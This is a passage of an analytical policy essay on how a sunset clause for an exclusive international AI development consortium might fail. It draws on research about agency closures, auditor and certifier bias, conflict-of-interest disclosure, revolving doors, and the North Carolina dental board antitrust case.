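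The difference is clearer in yearly terms. Lewis's agencies existed for 6,550 years in total, so about 3.8% of them ended in an average year. Kaufman's 15% over fifty years is about 0.3% a year. Half of a group of agencies would be gone after 18 years at a constant 3.8%, but only after more than two centuries at 0.3%. Lewis's sample is biased in the opposite direction from Kaufman's, however, because it contains only agencies founded after the Second World War, including some that Congress meant to be temporary, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation. Lewis's rate is probably the better guide to a newly founded body, and Kaufman's to one that has already lasted for decades.

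Lewis and Kaufman also disagree about what counts as an ending. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions changed while its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions in 1995. The Interstate Commerce Commission closed the same year, but Congress gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability* (Libgober, 2020) notes that Kaufman was readier to treat such a successor as the old agency under another name. An AI consortium whose legal monopoly passed to a successor would count as terminated by Lewis's definition, even though the monopoly would continue.

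Lewis names political turnover as one of the main causes of closure, because opponents who failed to prevent an agency's creation try to destroy it once they gain power. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices and angered southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary closed it and gave its functions to two other agencies, without needing to show that its work was finished. A consortium in which one country held most of the votes could likewise end after an election there, whether or not the world had met the sunset condition.

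A shortage of money may threaten agencies less than one would expect. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, built a mathematical model in which politicians learn about an agency before deciding whether to abolish it. If closing an agency is costly, the model predicts the fewest closures when the government's deficit is high. It also predicts that the risk of closure does not simply fall as an agency ages, because politicians need time to learn that an agency is failing. This contradicts a 1967 claim by the economist Anthony Downs.

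### What closure costs the staff

How hard officials resist closure should depend on what they would lose. Libgober examined about 200 million federal employment records from 1974 to 2016. He selected agencies that Congress had abolished at least partly because it thought special interests had captured them. He then matched their staff with similar federal employees and compared how the two groups fared after the closures.

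Libgober could detect no loss for most of the staff. They were no more likely to leave government employment, and their salaries did not suffer. Staff lost pay or jobs in a few cases and gained in a few others. When Congress replaced the much-criticized Commodity Exchange Authority in 1974, it moved the staff to a new and more prominent regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Libgober concludes from his case studies that staff do well when their agency has powerful supporters, its mission still seems necessary and their skills are hard to replace.

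A consortium's scientists would have very scarce skills, so fear of unemployment would probably give them little reason to delay opening. The comparison is weaker for administrators, because the US government can move an official from an abolished agency to another, whereas an international organization may have nowhere to send its staff. Employment records also don't cover other private stakes, such as a scientist's privileged access to computing power.

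### A sunset rule in use

Most public bodies have no end date. Under a sunset rule, an agency's authority lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The US Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits from defence contractors, worked under such a rule, and Libgober describes how it ended.

Between 1951 and 1977 the Board recovered about $1 billion and cost about $100 million to run. But Congress had to renew it often, and sometimes cut its budget and added loopholes when it did. By the early 1970s the Board was concentrating on smaller contractors and clearing the large ones after little analysis. One of its members, the banker Goodwin Chase, criticized these failings in a series of dissents, and reformers in Congress took up his cause. Defence-industry lobbyists spread doubts about whether the country needed the Board. Its authorization lapsed in 1976.

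Congress still funded it until March 1979. President Carter made Chase chairman. For more than two years the Board worked without clear legal authority, yet it recovered noticeably more money and issued new rules. Members of Congress introduced bills to extend, abolish or strengthen it, but none came to a vote. When the money ran out, the Senate rejected a short extension by about two to one.

Some contemporaries thought the industry had the Board closed because it was becoming effective. Its opponents in Congress argued that it was obsolete, since thousands of Defense Department auditors now checked contracts in advance. Libgober finds both accounts plausible. A similar dispute would arise over a consortium, because those who stood to profit from its end would also have a reasonable argument that its work was done.

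The case suggests that renewal dates give organized outsiders repeated chances to weaken or end an agency, which in a consortium would encourage early opening. But the date alone did not stop the Board while it still had money, so a consortium that lived on its own sales could continue for much longer. The Board's opponents spoke of "mothballing" it until the next war, but an AI monopoly would be much harder to revive. One case is not enough to tell how often sunset rules lead to closure, or whether the reviews are worth their cost.

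### International organizations end, but rarely on schedule

International organizations are closer to the consortium's situation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) covers 561 organizations that states created between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist. She revised the count to 216 in a later paper.

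The table shows how these public bodies ended, except for a few whose end is unclear. The last column is an inference about what the same ending would mean for an exclusive developer.

| How the organization ended | Number | Consequence for exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| A new organization replaced it | 61 | Could pass to the successor |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 | Ends by an explicit decision |
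| It fell into disuse, usually for ten years or more | 48 | Fades as states stop enforcing the ban |
| It merged with another organization or became part of one | 40 | Could pass to the other organization |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 | Ends on the planned date |

Excluding replacements and mergers, only 110 organizations ended, or about one in five. Planned endings were very rare, but this does not show that expiry clauses fail, because states create most international organizations without a fixed term and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out temporary bodies such as the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. To judge expiry clauses, we would need to know how many organizations had such a clause and outlived it.

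Outside upheavals explain much of when international organizations end. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organizations ended. The share was 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. In *What kills international organisations?* (2020), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni names such upheavals as a leading immediate cause, and finds that new organizations, those with few members and those without central structures are the most likely to end.

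An organization's purpose also affects whether it survives. Of the 47 organizations that existed when the First World War began, 16 ended during the war or in the decade after it. These included both of the security organizations but only two of the 19 technical ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that bodies that standardize postal rates or weights and measures are useful to everyone and threaten nobody. An AI consortium would do technical work, but its members would also care about it for military reasons. In Forethought's plan, it would begin with only nine members. On this evidence, a war or a break between its leading members is more likely to end it than a certificate that its task is complete.

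### Does a large staff keep an organization alive?

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, asked which features help an organization survive. They sampled 150 organizations from a list of 534, choosing at random within each region and policy field and adding a few prominent ones, such as the UN and NATO, if the random draw missed them. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had ended, 16 had been replaced and 9 had merged into other organizations.

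They used survival analysis, which estimates the *hazard*, the risk that an organization that has reached a given age will end soon afterwards. The method can include organizations that still exist. One founded in 2005 and active in 2014 counts as nine years without a death, and the researchers don't have to guess what happened to it later. The organizations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recorded as dead had lasted 23 years on average, but that figure leaves out survivors. Debre and Dijkstra's sample includes them, and its median lifespan is about 65 years.

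To compare large and small secretariats, they estimated an equation of this form, with other features of the organization included in the same way:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h(t) is the hazard at age t, and h₀(t) is the hazard for an otherwise identical organization with a small secretariat. x is 1 if the secretariat has more than 50 permanent staff and 0 if it has fewer. In the main estimate for the years since 1945, β is −2.22. Because e^(−2.22) is about 0.11, a large secretariat is associated with an 89% lower hazard. If organizations with small secretariats had a 2% chance of ending each year, a third of them would end within twenty years, compared with about 4% of those with large secretariats.

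In other versions of the model the reduction is between 77% and 90%, but these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the main estimate runs from about 41% to 98%, and only four large organizations in the sample ended: the League of Nations (after the Second World War), the Rhineland Commission (after German rearmament), the Soviet bloc's economic council COMECON (after the collapse of communism in Europe) and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics.

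Missing data might also exaggerate the effect. Exact staff numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the other 50 had ended. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organization as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy. An organization that had a large staff but was little written about could therefore be counted as a small one that ended.

Debre and Dijkstra call staff size the only significant predictor of whether an organization ends, although some of their results for voting rules and purpose depend on the organization's age. Organizations with majority voting were more likely to end in their first years, but less likely to after about a decade. Forethought's project would decide most matters by majority, so it might be easiest to close in its early years.

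The correlation has at least two explanations. Staff may defend their organization. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for larger contributions from other states and stayed open. States may also give large staffs to organizations they intend to keep, in which case the size of the staff would reflect the members' commitment and the staff would have little influence of their own. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this possibility and do not choose between the two explanations.

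They also found that a large staff did not protect an organization from being replaced by a new one. They had expected this, because officials often help to set up the successor and can move to it. But states that valued the work would also replace a faulty organization rather than abandon it, so the result fits both explanations. A better test would compare similar organizations whose staff numbers diverged for reasons unrelated to their members' support, such as a hiring freeze that affected only some of them.

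Research on national agencies gives another reason for doubt. *Why Perceived Size Matters for Agency Termination* (2016) reports that recent work had found only a very small effect of an agency's size, measured by its operating budget, on its survival. It argues that what people believe about an agency's size matters more. Budgets and staff numbers are different measures, but if bureaucratic resources were as powerful as the 89% suggests, we would expect them to have a larger effect in national governments too. The staff's own efforts probably explain only part of that figure.

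A consortium would certainly have more than 50 employees, so it would belong to the group of organizations that are rarely dissolved. Debre and Dijkstra treated all organizations above that threshold alike, including the European Union with its 43,000 employees, so their estimate does not show that 5,000 employees would protect a consortium better than 500.

They also tested whether a sunset clause or an amendment procedure in a treaty affects how long the organization lasts. They had expected such clauses to prolong its life by making it easier to adapt, but found no significant effect in either direction. This is weak evidence about sunset clauses, because a single yes-or-no variable covered both kinds of provision and most treaties had an amendment procedure.

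### Organizations that exist without functioning

An organization can survive while doing almost nothing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured the activity of international economic organizations from 1950 onwards. About 52% were functioning, 10% were essentially dead, and nearly 38% were "zombies", which still existed but showed little sign of activity. Organizations were more likely to be active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy independently. Gray also notes that some organizations survive by replacing their original mission with another.

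Some zombie organizations become active again. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012. In *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020), Gray therefore argues for placing organizations on a continuum rather than classifying them as either living or dead. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes judging an organization's vitality by comparing its meetings and activities with those in its own past.

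Inactivity could prolong a consortium's exclusivity or end it, depending on whether the laboratory or the states enforcing the exclusivity became inactive. If the laboratory lost its best people but national laws still forbade outside development, exclusivity would last although hardly anyone was using it, and the public would get neither the consortium's research nor anyone else's. If the laboratory stayed busy but states stopped inspecting data centres and prosecuting violations, exclusivity would end in practice without anyone declaring it over or judging whether opening was safe. A certifier who waited for the consortium itself to close would miss both situations.

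The consortium would probably attract excellent staff, at least at first, and Gray's evidence suggests this would make it less likely to become inactive. Once it had finished its safety research, it might also turn to medicine or climate modelling, and could argue that it still needed exclusive access to the most advanced systems.

### The end of a body and the end of its exclusive right

The counts of closures record whether a body ended, but not whether it ended at the right time. An agency that governments close forty years too late counts the same as one they close on the day its work is done. A low closure rate could mean that officials cling to their positions or that the work is still needed, and a high rate could mean that governments are disciplined or impatient.

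Few of these bodies held anything like an exclusive right, although some controlled who else could operate. The Civil Aeronautics Board had kept new trunk airlines out of the American market for decades when Congress voted in 1978 to open the industry to competition. The barrier began to come down years before the Board closed in 1985. This shows that a long-standing barrier can fall, but because Congress made the decision, it is little evidence of what the Board would have declared if the choice had been its own.

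The European Commission for the Control of the Danube had even greater powers. Founded in 1856 to regulate shipping on the lower river, it had its own ships, police and courts, collected dues from ships, borrowed on private markets and issued binding rules without its members' direct approval. It survived the First World War, although the victors expelled Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks its authority and expertise probably helped it survive. It ended in the late 1930s, when the Western powers lost control of the waterway. A consortium with its own income and legal powers might be similarly durable, but its end would depend on changes in the balance of power that no certifier controls.

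Its members could also leave. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) covers 532 organizations and finds that withdrawals do not generally make an organization more likely to die. A founding member's departure does, but an economically powerful member's departure is associated with survival, perhaps because the remaining members unite or carry out reforms. The United States would be both a founder and the most powerful member of Forethought's project, so the two findings point in opposite directions. If the United States left, the organization might well continue with its staff and treaty intact, but its exclusive right would be worth little because many of the companies best able to compete with it would no longer be subject to the ban.

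## Experiments and field data on certifiers with a stake in the result

To measure how far a private stake distorts a certifier's declaration, researchers need both the declaration and an independent measurement of the same fact. Few settings provide both. Counts of closed organizations, for example, don't show whether anyone misjudged when to close them. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers compared auditors' pollution readings with readings that independent engineers took at the same chimneys and drains, usually within a couple of weeks.

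### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Gujarat High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and can lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

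*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules. The last column of the table is an inference about how a treaty might copy each change.

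| | Usual arrangement | Arrangement tested | Possible equivalent for a consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Researchers assigned auditors at random | Governments draw the certifier by lot from a qualified pool |
| Payment | The plant pays, on average 24,000 rupees | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees | A fund whose size depends on neither opening nor delay |
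| Checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced | A second laboratory repeats a random sample of safety tests |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the repeats | A bonus for results that the second laboratory reproduces |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for suspended particles in the air, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because it was cheaper to invent a number just under the limit than to measure a low one. Across all pollutants, the auditors overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points.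 The new rules cut this to about 5 points.

The improvement was not due to better auditors. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not hired it. Duflo and colleagues also estimate that honest auditing was not more profitable, since taking the readings properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

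Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are given less weight. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator was much harsher on extreme violations than on small ones. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a reading exceeded the limit by less than half. For a consortium, this suggests that an honest certificate would change little unless governments had committed to acting on it.

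The trial tested the four changes as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. When the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the evidence is a comparison over time, and the researchers did not randomize the bonuses separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still win contracts if plants chose their auditors. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. A generous salary would therefore probably not be enough to keep a certifier honest.

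Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors still put 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings. Each year, a quarter to slightly over a third of plants submitted no audit, and the reform did not noticeably change this. A consortium could likewise avoid an unwelcome certificate by never requesting one, unless the treaty set a date for certification. Two years was too short to learn whether auditors and the people checking them would eventually collude.

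An auditor in Gujarat pleased the client by reporting compliance, whereas a certifier who depended on the consortium would please it by reporting that other developers were not ready. But the consortium would also want the same certifier to call its own models safe so that it could sell them. Governments could therefore require the certifier to use the same tests to judge the consortium's models and other developers' readiness. The certifier would then find it awkward to pass the consortium's model and fail a comparable one from another developer.

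### Bias that survives a reward for accuracy

An auditor who invents a reading presumably knows they are doing so, but someone judging whether the world is ready for open AI development would have no instrument to read and could sincerely reach the answer that suits them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on judgements of this kind.

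In the first, 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Their own valuations also leaned in the company's favour, but that difference was not statistically significant.

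Eight percentage points is a modest effect, and it comes from hypothetical cases. But the conditions encouraged caution. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and the participants had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. The only stake was a sentence naming an imaginary client, whereas an actual client can withdraw its fees.

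The second experiment tested whether people can put a bias aside when paid to. The 112 participants, who were not professional auditors, worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. Each agent first gave a valuation that both sides saw, and then gave the experimenters a private valuation after being told to make it as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of the one made by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. They could also bet on a more precise estimate for $6. The third experiment varied how close the agent's personal relationship with the client was.

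Moore and colleagues found that the agents' bias carried over into their private valuations. Agents who were only exaggerating for their clients should have stopped in private, so the researchers concluded that the agents believed what they had said. This agrees with the theory of "moral seduction" in Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, that professionals are often unaware how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

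The reward was only a few dollars, and a larger one might have made people try harder. Still, the result counts against relying on confidential estimates from a consortium's scientists. If governments distrusted the director's public statements, they could ask every scientist in confidence whether opening was safe. This would protect scientists who privately disagreed with the director, but it wouldn't correct for those who had spent years defending exclusivity and had come to believe their own arguments. A better precaution would be to choose certifiers who had never had to argue the consortium's case.

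The accuracy bonuses in Gujarat appear to have worked, whereas the reward in the laboratory did not remove the bias, probably because the tasks differed. An auditor could earn the bonus by going to the chimney and taking the measurement, but an agent in the laboratory could only reconsider an ambiguous valuation. The Gujarat trial also broke the tie between auditor and plant, so it does not show that rewards could overcome a tie that remained in place. Deciding to open would probably involve both measurement and judgement. Bonuses might improve the safety measurements, but would do less for the judgement about what they imply.

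The same bias could affect the sunset condition. Loewenstein, Sharek and Schoen studied how doctors assess policies on conflicts of interest with drug companies. According to Medical Xpress (2012), they found that doctors showed motivated bias about rules meant to govern their own behaviour, and that financial planners showed a similar but stronger pattern. If the consortium's scientists helped write the test for ending their monopoly, they might make it too strict before any certifier was involved.

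### Declaring the conflict

A treaty could instead require certifiers to declare their private stakes and let governments correct for them. In Crawford and Sobel's model of expert advice, the decision-maker knows the expert's bias and corrects for it fully, but real people seem to correct too little.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, ran experiments in which people estimated an unknown value with help from better-informed advisers. The estimators had an incentive to be accurate, but the advisers had an incentive to push the estimates up. Estimators gave the biased advice too much weight, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosing the conflict also made the advice worse, because advisers felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning and had a strategic reason to do so if they expected estimators to discount what they said. Estimators ended up worse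 off than they were without disclosure.

Disclosing a conflict of interest could prolong a consortium's monopoly. Suppose its scientists think three more years of exclusivity are enough but would like four. If governments don't know about this preference, the scientists ask for four years and get them. If the scientists declare it, they ask for five, expecting governments to subtract one. If governments subtract only six months, the monopoly lasts four and a half years, six months longer than without the declaration.

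In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers examined the two mechanisms separately and again concluded that disclosure can backfire. They think its benefits may still outweigh its risks, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for removing the conflict of interest.

Other experimenters have found more favourable results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions or social norms reduce the harm in some laboratory studies, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Their objection is reasonable, though Cain helped run the original experiments and is defending his own finding.

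In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a different team, Deck and Tracy (2020), had participants with reputations to protect advise clients on the value of jars of coins. They report that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse in such a market, but may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

A consortium would lack most of the conditions that weaken the effect in these experiments. Governments could not switch to a rival developer, and a certifier who makes only one declaration gets no feedback from earlier ones. However, a government has expert staff and months to think, unlike a volunteer guessing the contents of a jar. Disclosure would probably do less damage than in the laboratory, but there is no good reason to expect it to cancel the effect of a large stake.

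### Where the certifier works next

The Gujarat auditors depended on the plants for next year's fee. A salaried official doesn't, but may hope for a job with the people affected by his or her decisions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018), a working paper revised in 2024, examines whether such hopes influence examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether inventions deserve patents. Most applications come from law firms acting for inventors, and many examiners leave after a few years to join such firms. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one who also has a law degree can start at a firm on as much as $160,000.

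The researchers linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to their future employers than to other firms. In the strictest comparison, which adjusts for each examiner's general generosity and each firm's general success, the gap was about 8.5 percentage points. If this reflects favouritism, it changed the outcome of roughly one in twelve of the applications that examiners decided for their future employers.

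Several results make it less likely that examiners simply admire a particular firm's work, grant its applications on merit and later seek a job there.

- Examiners were also more generous to firms that might have hired them but did not. Firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer had a grant rate about 5 percentage points higher.
- The favour to future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in years of weak growth.
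- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the office did not.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires a secret bargain. An examiner may simply prefer not to annoy someone they will soon ask for a job. Supervisors had to approve junior examiners' decisions, but they were busy and had targets to meet, so they mostly signed what they were given.

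Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, have similar prospects, but the evidence about them points the other way. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. These lawyers might have been gentle in court to please future employers, or tough to display their skill. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

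SEC lawyers who left for private firms won larger damages in cases that involved any, and otherwise performed much like their colleagues. The results were clearest for those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm that ranked near the middle on how often it did this, those who joined one at the 75th percentile won 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. Although these firms earn their money by opposing the SEC, they apparently want lawyers who know how to win.

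However, lawyers who joined these specialist firms had weaker enforcement records on some measures if they had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. In those cases, the firm may have been hiring for connections more than skill.

### Why examiners and prosecutors differ

The two studies make different comparisons, so they conflict less than they seem to. Tabakovic and Wollmann compare how the same examiner treated a future employer and other applicants. deHaan and colleagues mainly compare lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed. A lawyer could be tougher than average overall and still go easy on one firm. The patent data show a similar pattern, in which patents granted by examiners who later left received 6–9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, except when the patents went to future or prospective employers.

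The jobs also differ in what an official can show a future employer. An official who wins a large award of damages publicly demonstrates skills that a defence firm can use. A patent examiner's strictness has no comparable value to a firm whose clients want patents. A lenient examiner can offer the firm the same knowledge of the patent system, and will have had fewer quarrels with it.

The SEC study also covers only what happens after the agency has decided to sue. An official could favour a firm earlier by not bringing a case, and the SEC does not publish data on people it investigated but never charged. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this point to The New York Times, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation. Hayes (2015), *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*,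 published alongside the final version of the study, discusses how the study measured career incentives and oversight. A consortium's decision not to start the certification process would be like an SEC decision not to bring a case, and would leave just as little trace.

Neither study covers senior leaders, whose position is closer to a consortium director's. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) cites an argument that movement between the SEC's division heads and industry may expose regulators to cultural biases. It concludes that the revolving door can be desirable at one agency and harmful at another.

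Evidence from other professions is also mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier studies of bank examiners mostly found no capture. Credit-rating analysts did give higher ratings to companies they later joined, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Career hopes can clearly bias official decisions, but the size of the bias varies too much to predict for a new kind of official.

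The effect on a consortium should depend mostly on who would hire its staff after opening. AI companies that the ban had shut out would want researchers with recent frontier experience. A certifier who hoped to join one of them would have a stronger incentive to approve than a patent examiner has, because opening would create the job as well as please the employer. The patent results suggest that the bias towards early opening would be strong if the newly opened industry were hiring heavily. But safety auditors, insurers and national regulators might also recruit from the consortium, and they would presumably value a record of finding faults. Staff who expected to work for them would have reason to be rigorous, like the SEC lawyers, and perhaps to keep looking for faults too long.

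Banning people from working in the industry after they leave the consortium would weaken their incentive to open early. But Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against taking their results as support for such "cooling-off" periods, which can discourage talented people from joining an agency and may reduce the effort of those who do. This would do serious harm to a consortium that depended on rare skills. The consortium could limit the harm by applying the ban only to the few people who certify and paying them well to accept it.

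### One judgement that nobody may ever check

The lessons about payment and appointment carry over most easily. If the consortium neither chose nor paid its certifiers, it would lose the influence that plants had over auditors in Gujarat. But it would be difficult to find someone neutral to do both. In Gujarat the regulator and the researchers had no share in the plants' profits, but the governments behind a consortium might own equity in it. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified certifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas a sole developer might employ most of the people qualified to judge it.

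Back-checks carry over less well. An engineer could return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but if a certifier declares that opening is unsafe, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise, so nobody can observe that a delay was needless. Certifiers who wanted to avoid being proved wrong could always declare opening unsafe.

Observers can see what happens after a decision to open, but they learn little about the certifier from it. In the earlier numerical example, a disinterested certifier opened when the probability of safety reached 90%, and one with a private gain from opening did so at 70%. Accidents would therefore follow one in ten of the first certifier's openings and three in ten of the second's. Suppose observers initially think either certifier equally likely. If opening goes well, they should lower their estimate that the certifier was biased only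 from 50% to about 44%. After an accident they should raise it to 75%, which still leaves one chance in four that the certifier was disinterested and unlucky.

These field studies had far more data. Duflo and colleagues analysed some 13,000 readings from audit reports, and the suspicious cluster just under the legal limit was visible only because there were so many. No single reading from that cluster would have proved anything. Patent examiners' favouritism likewise shows up as an average over many decisions, and it would be impossible to say which patents they should have refused.

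Governments could make the decision easier to check by dividing it up. A second laboratory could repeat a random fifth of the consortium's safety tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings. Certifiers could also make numerical predictions, such as how often a new safeguard will fail in the coming year, and build a record before the main decision. If governments opened development in stages, raising the compute threshold a little each time, they would have several outcomes to learn from. Over ten stages, the disinterested certifier in the example would expect one accident and the biased one three.

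These measures would test how well someone measures and forecasts, and would probably expose outright fabrication. They would be less informative about the last step, because a series of safe openings at lower levels of capability might not reveal a danger that appears only in the most advanced systems. That step would still depend on judging ambiguous evidence, and Moore and colleagues found that bias in such judgements persisted even when people were rewarded for accuracy.

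## What self-regulatory organizations have done when their own interests were at stake

Unlike auditors and patent examiners, who judge other people's businesses, a consortium that certified the end of its own monopoly would decide whether competitors could enter its field. Many professional licensing boards make similar decisions, because their members work in the markets they regulate. One such board in the United States defended its conduct before the Supreme Court.

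### Dentists and teeth whiteners

The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners licenses the state's dentists. Six of its eight members must be practising dentists, and the state's other dentists elect them. Dental hygienists elect the seventh member, and the governor appoints the eighth to represent consumers.

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 people without dental licences were offering the same service for less, some of them from kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners. Most complaints were about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). The Board put a dentist in charge of an investigation, and neither its hygienist member nor its consumer member took part.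 From 2006 it sent at least 47 letters ordering whiteners and their suppliers to stop, and many letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. It also suggested that mall operators expel the kiosks, and soon only dentists whitened teeth in the state. Eight of the ten people who served on the Board in those years had earned substantial fees from whitening.

State law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry. The Board could have written a formal rule, which an independent commission would have reviewed, or asked a court to stop the whiteners. It sent letters instead, which avoided both reviews. A consortium could extend its monopoly in the same way without changing the sunset condition. If a cheap narrow system, which the MAGIC proposal would exempt from the ban, began to take customers from the consortium, the consortium's lawyers could write to the system's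 makers claiming that it was general-purpose and therefore illegal. Most small companies would probably comply, and the member states might never hear about it.

The Board claimed to be protecting the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, rejected this claim because there was ample evidence that non-dentists could whiten teeth safely. The FTC could reach that conclusion because whitening was a simple procedure that many non-dentists had performed. Few outsiders could check a claim that a competitor's AI model was unsafe.

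One lawsuit cannot show how often licensing boards behave like this, and the FTC presumably chose a flagrant case. But even the dissenting judges, who sided with the Board, accepted that professions have often used licensing to serve themselves. The case also fits Stigler's theory of entry barriers.

### What counts as supervision

American antitrust law forbids competitors to join forces to exclude a rival, but since 1943 the Supreme Court has exempted policies that a state adopts as its own. The Board claimed this exemption as a state agency, and in February 2015 the Court ruled against it, six to three, because the state had not supervised its campaign against whiteners. When a controlling number of a board's members are active in the market it regulates, the board is exempt only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises how the board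 applies it.

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that professional standards and private motives can blend in a way that even the people concerned find hard to notice, and it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. Moore and colleagues found something similar in their experiments on auditors. The Court said the details of supervision depend on the circumstances, but it named four things that a supervisor always needs. The right-hand column of the table is an inference about what each would mean for a consortium.

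| Requirement for the supervisor | Equivalent for a consortium |
|---|---|
| Reviews the substance of the decision as well as the procedure | Examines the safety evidence, instead of only checking that the certifier followed the rules |
| Can veto or change the decision | Can end exclusivity against the consortium's wishes, or refuse a premature opening |
| Actually makes a decision, since the mere possibility of review is not enough | Confirms or rejects every declaration, so that silence never counts as approval |
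| Does not take part in the market | Owns no share of the consortium and no AI company that is waiting to enter |

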